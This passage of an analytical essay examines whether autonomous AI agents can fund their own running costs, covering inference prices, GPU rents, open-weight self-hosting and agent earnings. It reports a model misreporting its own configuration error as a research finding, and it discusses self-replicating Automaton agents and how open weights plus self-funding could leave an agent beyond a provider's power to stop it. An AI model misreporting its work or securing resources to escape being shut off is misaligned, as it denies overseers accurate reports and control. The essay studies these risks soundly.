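There are reasons to expect token use to rise. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that recent progress in AI depends heavily on spending more on inference. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. He thinks the training that produces them helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, so users who want the better performance must pay for the extra tokens every time. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that rapid growth in the inference used by deployed systems would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because anyone can download such a model but they still have to pay to run it.

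Longer tasks also raise an agent's running cost. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates the cost of having an agent do work that would take a person an hour. It uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, and divides the cost of reaching a given horizon by the horizon's length. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

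These figures are probably too high. Ord points out that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates based on o1, an older, expensive model. METR's chart shows how much an agent may spend on each task to reach a given horizon. Dividing this budget by the horizon also overstates the cost of an ordinary task of that length, because the budget has to cover successes on much longer tasks. Using METR's tasks, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for work that takes a software engineer an hour.

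A rising cost per task may only mean that agents are doing larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in cost relative to what a person would charge for the same job. A self-funding agent can afford larger bills if larger jobs pay more, but its margin shrinks as its costs approach what a person would charge. The essay suggests that progress in 2025 probably came mostly from larger jobs done at a similar fraction of human cost. Its data are invented, so they illustrate what to measure but aren't evidence that this happened.

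In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that new abilities can be expensive at first, but argued that the expense does not last. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available at its release, so the comparison could not show how cheap the same ability became later. Smaller models come to match larger ones, newer models reason in fewer tokens, and hardware improves. Denain estimated that together these changes cut the cost of a given ability very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

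Such a collapse has already happened with reasoning models. Du found that their tokens went from 83 times the price of other models' tokens to about half that price within two quarters, after DeepSeek-R1 entered the market. But Denain thinks the decline may slow, because models below a certain size may not work well as general agents, no matter how developers train them.

Ord and Denain mostly answer different questions, Ord about what the best agent costs and Denain about how the cost of a fixed ability changes. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, had already described both trends as happening at once.

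Suppose the best agent's bill triples every year, while the cost of any given level of ability falls 10-fold. An agent whose ability stays the same pays a tenth as much after a year. An agent that always stays one year behind the best pays only a thirtieth of what the best agent pays at the time, but its bill still triples every year because it needs more ability each year.

Which of these agents a self-funding agent resembles depends on its customers. Some work, such as filling in forms, has a fixed standard, and customers won't pay extra for work that exceeds it. An agent doing this work can keep moving to cheaper models, so its inference bill can fall sharply. In other work, customers choose the best of several bidders, or the agent trades against rivals who have just upgraded. The agent must then keep up, and Ord's question applies. Epoch's test of real work suggests that even the leading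 models are not yet good enough for some professional tasks, so an agent selling that work has little room to save by using cheaper ones. Costs fall fastest for routine work, but that work will also attract other cheap agents.

Users have responded to lower prices by doing more. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports this recent growth among OpenAI's researchers, valuing their usage at API prices. CatalystNeuro likewise argues that people spend more on intelligence in total when it gets cheaper. But these users chose to buy more work, whereas an agent trying to stay solvent could keep its workload constant and save the difference. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of the minimum an agent needs to survive.

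### Longer tasks and accumulating errors

An agent's bill can grow faster than the length of its task, even if the agent makes no mistakes, because the model rereads the whole record of the task in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 930,000 tokens in a 30-round task and 3.66 million in a 60-round task, almost four times as many for twice the rounds.

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code or single-answer coding puzzles, mostly because of this re-reading. Agents can re-read less by summarising old steps, but they risk losing information they need later. Providers charge much less for cached text, which the model has recently processed, but it was still the largest part of the cost in a detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent's running cost therefore depends heavily on the price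 of cached text, which estimates of falling prices based on exam questions may not track closely.

Errors could make costs grow much faster still. Suppose an agent is as likely to make a fatal mistake in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. If it completes half of all four-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of eight-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 16-hour tasks. When it fails it starts again, so a 16-hour task takes 16 attempts on average. In general,

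cost per success = c · L · 2^(L/H)

where c is the cost of each hour of task length attempted, L is the length of the task and H is the agent's time horizon.

Ord proposed this kind of constant risk after studying METR's results. Gus Hamilton later found that a risk which falls during the task fits about as well, and Ord has accepted that Hamilton is probably right. Falling risk changes the exponent from L/H to (L/H)^κ, where κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models at the time. The next table assumes a cost of $2 an hour, a four-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7.

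| Task length | Cost per success, constant risk | Cost per success, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2.38 | $2.60 |
| 4 hours | $16 | $16 |
| 16 hours | $512 | $199 |
| 40 hours | $81,920 | $2,580 |

Costs grow faster than task length in both columns, but the two estimates for a 40-hour task differ 32-fold. METR's results include few tasks that long, so the evidence supports the general claim much better than any specific forecast of the cost of a week's work.

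Both columns also assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which seems wrong because all eight of Bai and colleagues' models failed on the same 100 problems. Retrying helps when an agent has been unlucky, but it wastes money when the problem is beyond the agent's ability. The time a task would take a person doesn't reliably predict its cost either. Software experts' estimates of that time had only a modest rank correlation (0.32) with the tokens that agents used, and about 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

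If an agent's ability and tasks stay the same, a 13-fold fall in the price of inference cuts the inference cost of each success 13-fold, however many attempts it takes. Accumulating errors therefore slow the fall in running cost only if the agent moves on to longer tasks, or if each failure also wastes money on things other than inference. Their main effect is to determine which tasks the agent can afford to attempt.

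### The cost of a completed task

The most useful figure for a self-funding agent would be its cost per completed task, including failed attempts. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes such a measure, cost-of-pass, which combines success with inference cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. At those rates, the $30-a-day agent would cost $6.98 or $13.43 a day after a year. But the two rates are far apart, and mathematics problems are a poor proxy for paid work.

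The 2026 data on agents mostly show how costs vary between runs and models, and there is little on how they change over time. When Bai and colleagues ran an agent four times on the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread of 1.34-fold across reruns of identical coding tasks, and no change in the task description narrowed it.

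In Bai and colleagues' data, accuracy rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files.

Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. A model with a lower list price can therefore cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* credits Chen and colleagues with discovering this mismatch. An agent that switches models to get the same benchmark score for less money would need to test each new model on its own tasks first.

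An agent would also struggle to set its prices. Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use before starting. The estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at most), and all the models guessed too low. An agent that quoted fixed prices based on such estimates would tend to undercharge, and might lose money even on work it completed successfully.

### Subscriptions and per-token billing

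The same work can cost very different amounts depending on how the agent pays. *The 105× Subscription Leverage* (2026), a blog post published under the name of Bob, an autonomous coding agent, estimates Bob's own running costs. Bob ran about 54 sessions a day, mostly for coding and for shorter monitoring and social media tasks. These would have cost about $21,000 a month at API prices, but Bob used a flat subscription at $200 a month. In 30 days it completed 113 pieces of work (85 accepted code changes and 28 resolved issues). Each cost $1.77 under the subscription and would have cost $186 at API prices.

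The post gives an uncertainty of 50% either way, because the agent kept no record of its tokens. The true gap is probably smaller than 105-fold, because the post seems to allow little for caching. A typical session had 15 turns, each of which re-read about 80,000 tokens, for a total of 1.2 million. At the full price of $15 per million, re-reading would cost $18 of the $26 that the post assigns to a session. If re-reading cost a tenth as much, the session would cost about $10, and the gap would still be about 55-fold.

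An agent cannot pay for its subscription with the time it saves a developer. The post confuses this kind of value with income when it concludes that self-funding is already achievable at subscription prices because each piece of work needs to generate only $1.77 in value.

The choice of price still has a serious effect on measurement. If this agent earned $1,000 a month, its coverage ratio would be 5 under the subscription and about 0.05 at API prices, so it would be self-funding only under the subscription. Whether it can keep running depends on what it actually pays, but the API price may be a better guide to whether it could survive elsewhere if its provider cancelled the subscription.

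The price of a subscription also doesn't automatically fall when inference gets cheaper. A $200 plan costs $200 until the provider changes the price, and until then the agent benefits only if the provider raises the plan's usage limits. The agent's coverage ratio could stay the same through several years of falling model prices and then jump when the provider changes the plan's terms.

Providers could plausibly move agents from flat-rate subscriptions to charges based on use. Bai and colleagues point out that flat rates work for chatbots because a typical user's consumption is limited and predictable, whereas an agent can use many tokens even on a simple problem. They expect usage-based charges to remain the most practical option for agents until cost estimates improve. On the blog post's figures, moving the agent from its subscription to API prices would immediately raise its bill 105-fold,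 cancelling about 22 months of price falls at 13-fold a year.

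## Small open-weight models and the lowest possible running cost

An agent's lowest possible running cost depends on the smallest model that can do its work and the price of hardware to run that model. In 2026, small models kept improving, but the rent for most of the chips they run on rose.

### How capability moves into smaller models

A graphics card runs a model at a useful speed only if the model's parameters fit in the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, has 32 GB. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB and does not fit. The simplest remedy is to store each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 16 GB, which leaves room for the text it is processing. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but the model also runs faster because the card has less data to read for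 each token.

Developers also get more out of each parameter by training on more data. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those a model uses for each token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times more data per parameter than an influential 2022 study had found optimal. The extra training can be worth its price because a smaller model is cheaper each time it runs.

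In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes out solutions to many problems, and the developer trains a small one (the student) to predict those solutions token by token, so the student learns from worked reasoning as well as final answers. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% with the same number of parameters. Four months later, a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61%. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, the 32B student gained just 4 points, so distillation improved some abilities much more than others.

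### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that fit on an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 the previous December. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks.

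Epoch's list shows no newer study of consumer cards, but there are several 2026 estimates for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models since January at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months. Models like these don't fit on a gaming card. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill 18 RTX 5090s even at 4 bits per parameter.

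The most recent evidence on consumer cards comes from people who use them. In a talk published by the developer conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in about 18 months. Since large open models are about four months behind the frontier, this implies a lag of 22 months, nearly twice Epoch's upper figure. Osman called the forecast conservative. The investor Tunguz reports a similar lag for phones, with Google's Gemma 4 E4B matching GPT-4o on a test of short programming problems after 23 months. For agent work, a lag of one to two years seems a safer assumption than 6 to 12 months.

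### Buying tokens or running the weights

An agent can buy tokens from a provider, which can close its account. It can also run an open-weight model, which no developer can withdraw, on hardware that it rents or that somebody owns on its behalf. The Decoder reported, for example, that MiniMax released M2.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and redistribute the model. A company that rents out hardware can still end a lease, but the agent can run the same model elsewhere.

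An agent can also buy tokens for an open-weight model from a hosting company. Competing hosts offer the same models, so an agent barred by one can move to another without changing models or renting a chip.

Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for M2.5, which is the price its seller, MiniMax, advertises for continuous use at 100 tokens a second. MiniMax advertises $0.30 an hour at half that speed. An hour at the higher speed produces 360,000 tokens, which cost $0.86 at the output price of $2.40 per million. The remaining $0.14 buys about 450,000 tokens of input at $0.30 per million.

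A working agent reads far more than that. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task in 22.8 minutes, or 9.3 million an hour. At 100 tokens a second, it can output at most 137,000 tokens per task, so nearly all the tokens are input. This usage costs $2.80 to $3.50 an hour at full price, or about $0.50 to $1.40 if 90% of the input is cached text at a tenth of the price. MiniMax's claim of a dollar an hour is therefore about right for an agent that uses caching well, but roughly three times too low without caching. A dollar an hour is $24 a day, which is what the $30-a-day agent described earlier spends on inference.

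Open models are not always the cheapest. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that the 80% price cut had made GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. Published prices support her claim. Tunguz gives Luna's price after the cut, and *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) gives the prices DeepSeek introduced in August.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
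|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | Closed | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 30, 2026 | Closed | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, 50 tokens a second | Open | $0.15 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 |

Luna went from by far the most expensive of these models to nearly the cheapest in one step. Among the most capable models, open-weight ones were still cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

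### Why a lone agent pays more per token

To produce a token, a chip must read the parameters the model uses for that token from memory. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip can read them once and produce the next token for many users. Serving 50 users therefore takes much less than 50 times as long as serving one. A provider keeps its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers in different time zones. An agent that has a chip to itself pays for it even while waiting for a web page to load.

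The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that faster service raises the cost per token for large companies that own their hardware. Its *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* lists a cost on Nvidia's B200 chip of $0.11 per million tokens when each user gets 46 tokens a second, and $0.20 when each gets 65. The cost rises because each chip can serve fewer users at the higher speed, and an agent that has a chip to itself is the extreme case.

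Suppose that a model like M2.5 needs four H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips of the older "Hopper" generation. Suppose also that the four together can produce 4,000 output tokens a second for many users, but only 100 for a single agent. Those are assumptions, but the prices are real. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the rent for one chip in October, so the server costs $10.96 an hour. MiniMax's own claim of $1 for 360,000 output tokens is equivalent to $2.78 per million, including some input. Self-hosting costs the same as buying tokens when

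u = r / (0.0036 · s · p)

- u is the share of the server's capacity in use.
- r is the rent per hour, here $10.96.
- s is the number of output tokens per second at full capacity, here 4,000.
- p is the provider's price per million output tokens, here $2.78.
- 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.

The result is 27%.

| Use of the server | Share of capacity | Cost per million output tokens |
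|---|---|---|
| One agent, generating half the time | 1.25% | $60.90 |
| One agent, generating all the time | 2.5% | $30.40 |
| 11 agents, generating all the time | 27% | $2.78 |
| 20 agents, generating all the time | 50% | $1.52 |
| Full capacity | 100% | $0.76 |

A single self-hosting agent pays 11 times the provider's price even if it never pauses. Self-hosting becomes cheaper only when about 11 agents share the server and all have enough work, so it suits a group of copies much better than an individual. Against M2.5's slower version, which costs $1.67 per million output tokens on the same basis, the share of capacity the agents must use to break even rises to 46%. Any further cut in token prices raises that share again, unless the agents can also switch to a more efficient model.

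Running a small model on a purchased graphics card is much cheaper. At $2,500 spread over three years, an RTX 5090 costs $2.28 a day. If it draws 600 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $2.16, for a total of $4.44 a day, not counting the rest of the computer. But the agent gets a weaker model, needs the $2,500 upfront, and depends on a person to install the card.

### Rents rose while token prices fell

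The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Until late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became available. But agents and open-weight models greatly increased demand for inference, and a steep rise in memory prices made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed buying them. Chips available on demand, without a long contract, sold out.

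The increase was uneven. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked median advertised rents from October 2024 to November 2026. Rents rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. Some of this movement may come from monthly changes in which providers and chips were on offer. Advertised rents can also differ a lot from what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes reported a median advertised rent of $3.53 for H100s, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions.

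In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) describes how token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year. On an earnings call in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price (东方财富网, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). She argued that cheaper tokens had increased demand for chips. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, was processing 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier.

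Rents and token prices can diverge because the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour varies. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. On that basis, a provider that paid 40% more for each unit could still have cut its cost per token by a fifth. The rest of the 60% fall presumably came from more efficient models, thinner profit margins and customers switching to cheaper models. An agent that rents old chips can benefit from more efficient models, but not from newer hardware or providers' thinner margins.

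Scarcity therefore made self-hosting more expensive while the price of tokens fell. At $1.70 per chip, the four-chip server would have cost $6.80 an hour, and self-hosting would have paid off at 17% of capacity instead of 27%. The comparison is rough because the two rents come from different indexes. Still, people renting H100s in this period clearly did not benefit from the 30% annual fall in hardware prices that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

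Contract terms may be a bigger obstacle than the rent. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals are for six months or longer, that large hosts prefer at least a year, and that the shortage has let them demand more money in advance. A year's rent on the four-chip server at October's price is about $96,000. An agent that earns $50 a day could not afford such a contract and would have to find short-term capacity, which has often sold out.

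### Low prices or irrevocable access

An agent that earns $50 a day and has $6 of other daily costs can fund itself if it buys M2.5's tokens at $1 an hour. Its running cost is then $30 a day and its coverage ratio is 1.67. If it rents its own four-chip server instead, its running cost is $269 a day and its ratio is 0.19. The agent can therefore fund itself only while a provider is willing to sell it tokens.

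If no open-weight models existed, the agent could buy tokens from Luna at a similar price, and its coverage ratio would hardly change. However, OpenAI could then stop the agent by closing its account, however much money it had. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off an agent that already has the weights. Irrevocable access therefore matters more than low prices to anyone who worries that self-funding makes an agent hard to stop.

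Price still matters in two ways. Luna might never have become so cheap without open competitors, although only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models. And an agent can use weights that no one can revoke only if it can pay for somewhere to run them. Buying open-model tokens from competing hosts avoids most of that expense, but at least one host must accept the agent as a customer. If they all refused, the agent would need its own hardware, which would make the $50-a-day agent insolvent.

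This makes refusal by providers a stronger safeguard than the existence of open weights might suggest, though perhaps a temporary one. The cost of operating without a provider could fall from $263 a day to about $4 as work that now needs four data-centre chips becomes possible on one gaming card. Based on the lags above, that would take one to two years for any given ability.

### The cheapest model able to earn

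These calculations matter only if the model can do paid work. Osman said in the talk published by AI Engineer that no local model could run successfully in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until July 2025. The first that could, GLM 4.5 Air, needed at least four older gaming cards. Before then, an agent on a single card could have cost very little to run and still earned nothing from this kind of work.

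An agent running on a small model may earn some money but complete too few jobs to cover its costs. Suppose an agent attempts 40 jobs a day at $1.50 each and is paid only for those it completes. With a small model on an owned card, it completes 10% of them and earns $6, but the card and other expenses cost $10.44. With the larger M2.5, it completes 60% and earns $36, against a running cost of $30. The agent is self-funding only with M2.5, even though the small model costs less to run.

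An agent may also need considerable reserves to earn money illegally, even if its everyday running cost is very low. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, enough to run M2.5 for six weeks at a dollar an hour.

For longer jobs, the cheapest model able to earn may be a closed one. Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, so the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When closed models complete half of all 12-hour tasks, the best open ones complete half of those that take about seven hours. An agent can then use either kind for seven-hour jobs, but for 12-hour jobs it has to buy from a closed provider for the next few months. That provider can cut it off.

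## What agents earn, and how competition lowers it

The third step in the argument for drift is that an agent's income falls more slowly than its costs. There is much less evidence on income than on model prices. Benchmarks measure how much commercially useful work agents can finish, but the evidence on what they earn from it is limited to a few business trials and accounts of individual agents.

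### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring how much paid work agents can do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

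When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 on many other benchmarks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this result as a large and important gain.

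The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety limited an agent's spending to $50 a project, or $150 with Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The limit for Fable 5.2 is an assumption. If every successful project had earned the average fee and every failure had earned nothing, these rates would have produced the following results.

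| Model | Automation rate | Average fee earned per attempt | Spending limit | Surplus or loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | −$12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | −$55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 | $150 | +$98 |

Most projects finished below the limit, so the table probably overstates the inference bill. It could also overstate the fees if agents succeed mainly on the cheaper projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, which makes this less likely. By these estimates, agents may have gone from losing money to making it on this kind of work during 2026.

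But nobody paid the agents. The evaluators gave each agent a job, whereas a freelancer has to find a client, win the work against other bidders, agree on changes and collect payment. For up to 24 hours a project, the Center for AI Safety also supplied a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where a task needed it, a data-centre graphics chip. A self-funding agent would have to pay for these.

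Failures would also do more harm in a market than on a benchmark, because clients can leave bad reviews or demand refunds. An agent with a 41.3% success rate would disappoint most of its clients. It would do better to submit only its good work, but models are poor at telling which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, calibrated on older models, that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge caught every good project, an agent relying on it would submit nearly two bad projects for each good one.

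One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why checking is hard. For a bathroom redesign, it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents still struggle to operate.

The $600 average is also a price that people charged each other. It may not last once many agents can do the same work.

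### Work to an employer's standard

Epoch AI's tests on its own work were less encouraging. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The top models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

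A customer might not notice the mistakes immediately. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment.

No model met the employee standard in November either. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models that fell short include the two that top Epoch's general index of capabilities. Yet Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, matched professionals on two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index. One likely reason is that a freelance brief includes everything the worker needs, while an employee has to gather much of the context.

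Epoch's tests may make agents look somewhat less employable than they are, because removing tasks that models can do leaves the ones they still fail. For example, when Fable 5.1 became able to produce an acceptable basic chart most of the time, Epoch removed that task from the test and began partly automating it. The result still matters for income, because work that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't earn 65% of the fee. Either the customer refuses to pay or somebody has to find and fix the mistakes, which adds to the checking costs described earlier.

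### Running a business

An agent can also try to earn money by running a business. Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives a model a starting balance and a vending machine to run, and scores it on the money it has at the end. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. In the first trial, in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly by giving discounts and selling some items below cost. Newer models did considerably better in a second trial later that year, but they too are now several generations old. People also set up and restocked the shop, so even a profit would not have shown that a model could support itself alone.

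Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a more open task. He asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about park and water projects that local governments were planning but had not yet put out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 governments for the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

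Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if it had come from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the launch because he feared the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. He thought a few hours of human work a week might be enough to make a real attempt at the business.

The plan would bring in about $55 a day if it met its target, well above the $30 a day that the example agent in earlier sections costs to run. But the model put the chance of success at only 20% to 40%. If failure meant no income, expected revenue would be $11 to $22 a day, and the business would not break even at that cost. The experiment is good evidence that a model can plan a business, but it leaves open whether a model can find and keep customers.

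### Two attempts at self-funding

An AI agent that writes as samiopenlife has published accounts of its own finances. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports that the agent had an inference budget of $30 a day and earned $50, all from building one bot for one client in its second week. That gives a coverage ratio of 0.02.

According to the log, the agent tried five ways to earn income, and all of them failed within 40 days. Two publishing platforms, dev.to and Zenn, closed its accounts without giving a reason. A third, Qiita, limited how often it could post. Clients on NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace for AI agents, rejected all its bids, and a listing on ClawGig, a similar marketplace, brought no jobs.

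None of these problems came from the price of inference. With the $50 unchanged, that price would have had to fall 47-fold for the agent to break even over the whole period, which would take about 18 months at a rate of 13-fold a year. The agent also earned nothing for more than two months of the 79 days, and no price cut could have made it self-funding during that time.

The log deserves only moderate trust. Its author uses it to ask readers for support and to offer a collection of essays for sale, and so gains from seeming to be in need. No outside records confirm the figures, and the total spent is exactly 79 times $30, which suggests a budget rather than a sum of actual bills. The obstacles it describes are believable, though. Qu and colleagues name identity checks, CAPTCHAs and rules against automated accounts among the main barriers to self-funding agents. They add that an agent dealing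 with the public is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads, for example to make it send funds to the wrong person.

Automaton, an open-source project by Conway Research, runs agents that must pay for their own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. As its balance falls, an agent moves to cheaper models and drops everything except the search for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with a surplus can start a copy of itself and give it initial funds. According to AI Explorer's *Automaton*, more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch.

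That number is weak evidence of income, since anyone curious can register an agent with a few commands. The article gives no figures for earnings or for how many agents lasted, and it is an anonymous, second-hand account that mostly repeats the project's own description. A count of the agents still running after several months without added money from their owners would be far more useful.

In this design, an agent short of money switches to a cheaper model, which lowers its bill but may leave it unable to do work customers would pay for. Denis Romanovskiy, an executive at the software company SoftSwiss, doubted that current agents' memory, planning and tool use were reliable enough for them to operate unsupervised. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that such projects produce garbage instead of solving real problems.

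None of these cases documents an agent that paid its full running cost from its own income for a sustained period. The closest is the agent cited earlier that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, but the money came through one platform and the figure covers only that week. There could well be successful agents that haven't been publicized, since an owner with a profitable method has good reason to keep it from competitors.

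### When rivals' costs fall too

Even an agent that finds customers may not benefit from cheaper inference, because its rivals' costs fall as well. Qu and colleagues illustrate their account with an agent that takes in $5 and pays out $0.75. Suppose the $5 is the price of one job, the $0.75 is the cost of inference for that job, and the agent has $6 a day in other costs. Each job leaves $4.25, so two jobs a day cover the $6.

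If inference became ten times cheaper, the job would need $0.075 of inference. That drop would take about 11 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, or 18 months at 4.7-fold. If competition pushed the job's price down to $0.09, the agent would keep $0.015 per job and need 400 jobs to cover the same $6.

In general, an agent breaks even when

n = F / (P − c)

- n is the number of jobs it completes in a day.
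- F is its other daily costs, here $6.
- P is the price of a job.
- c is the inference cost of a job.

Multiplying both sides by P gives the income the agent needs:

n · P = F / (1 − c/P)

The income an agent needs therefore depends on inference cost as a share of the price, and the number of jobs it needs depends on the cents left over from each job. The next table compares different prices, with jobs rounded up to whole numbers.

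| Situation | Price | Inference per job | Left per job | Jobs needed a day | Running cost at that number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5.00 | $0.75 | $4.25 | 2 | $7.50 |
| Inference 10 times cheaper, same price | $5.00 | $0.075 | $4.925 | 2 | $6.15 |
| Price also 10 times lower | $0.50 | $0.075 | $0.425 | 15 | $7.13 |
| Price close to cost | $0.09 | $0.075 | $0.015 | 400 | $36.00 |

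Cheaper inference hardly helps this agent even when the price of the job stays at $5, because inference was a small part of its bill. Competition can hurt the agent far more than cheaper inference helps it. In the last row, each job costs a tenth of what it did at the start, but the agent needs almost five times as much income and 200 times as many jobs. A lower cost per job therefore doesn't show that self-funding has become easier.

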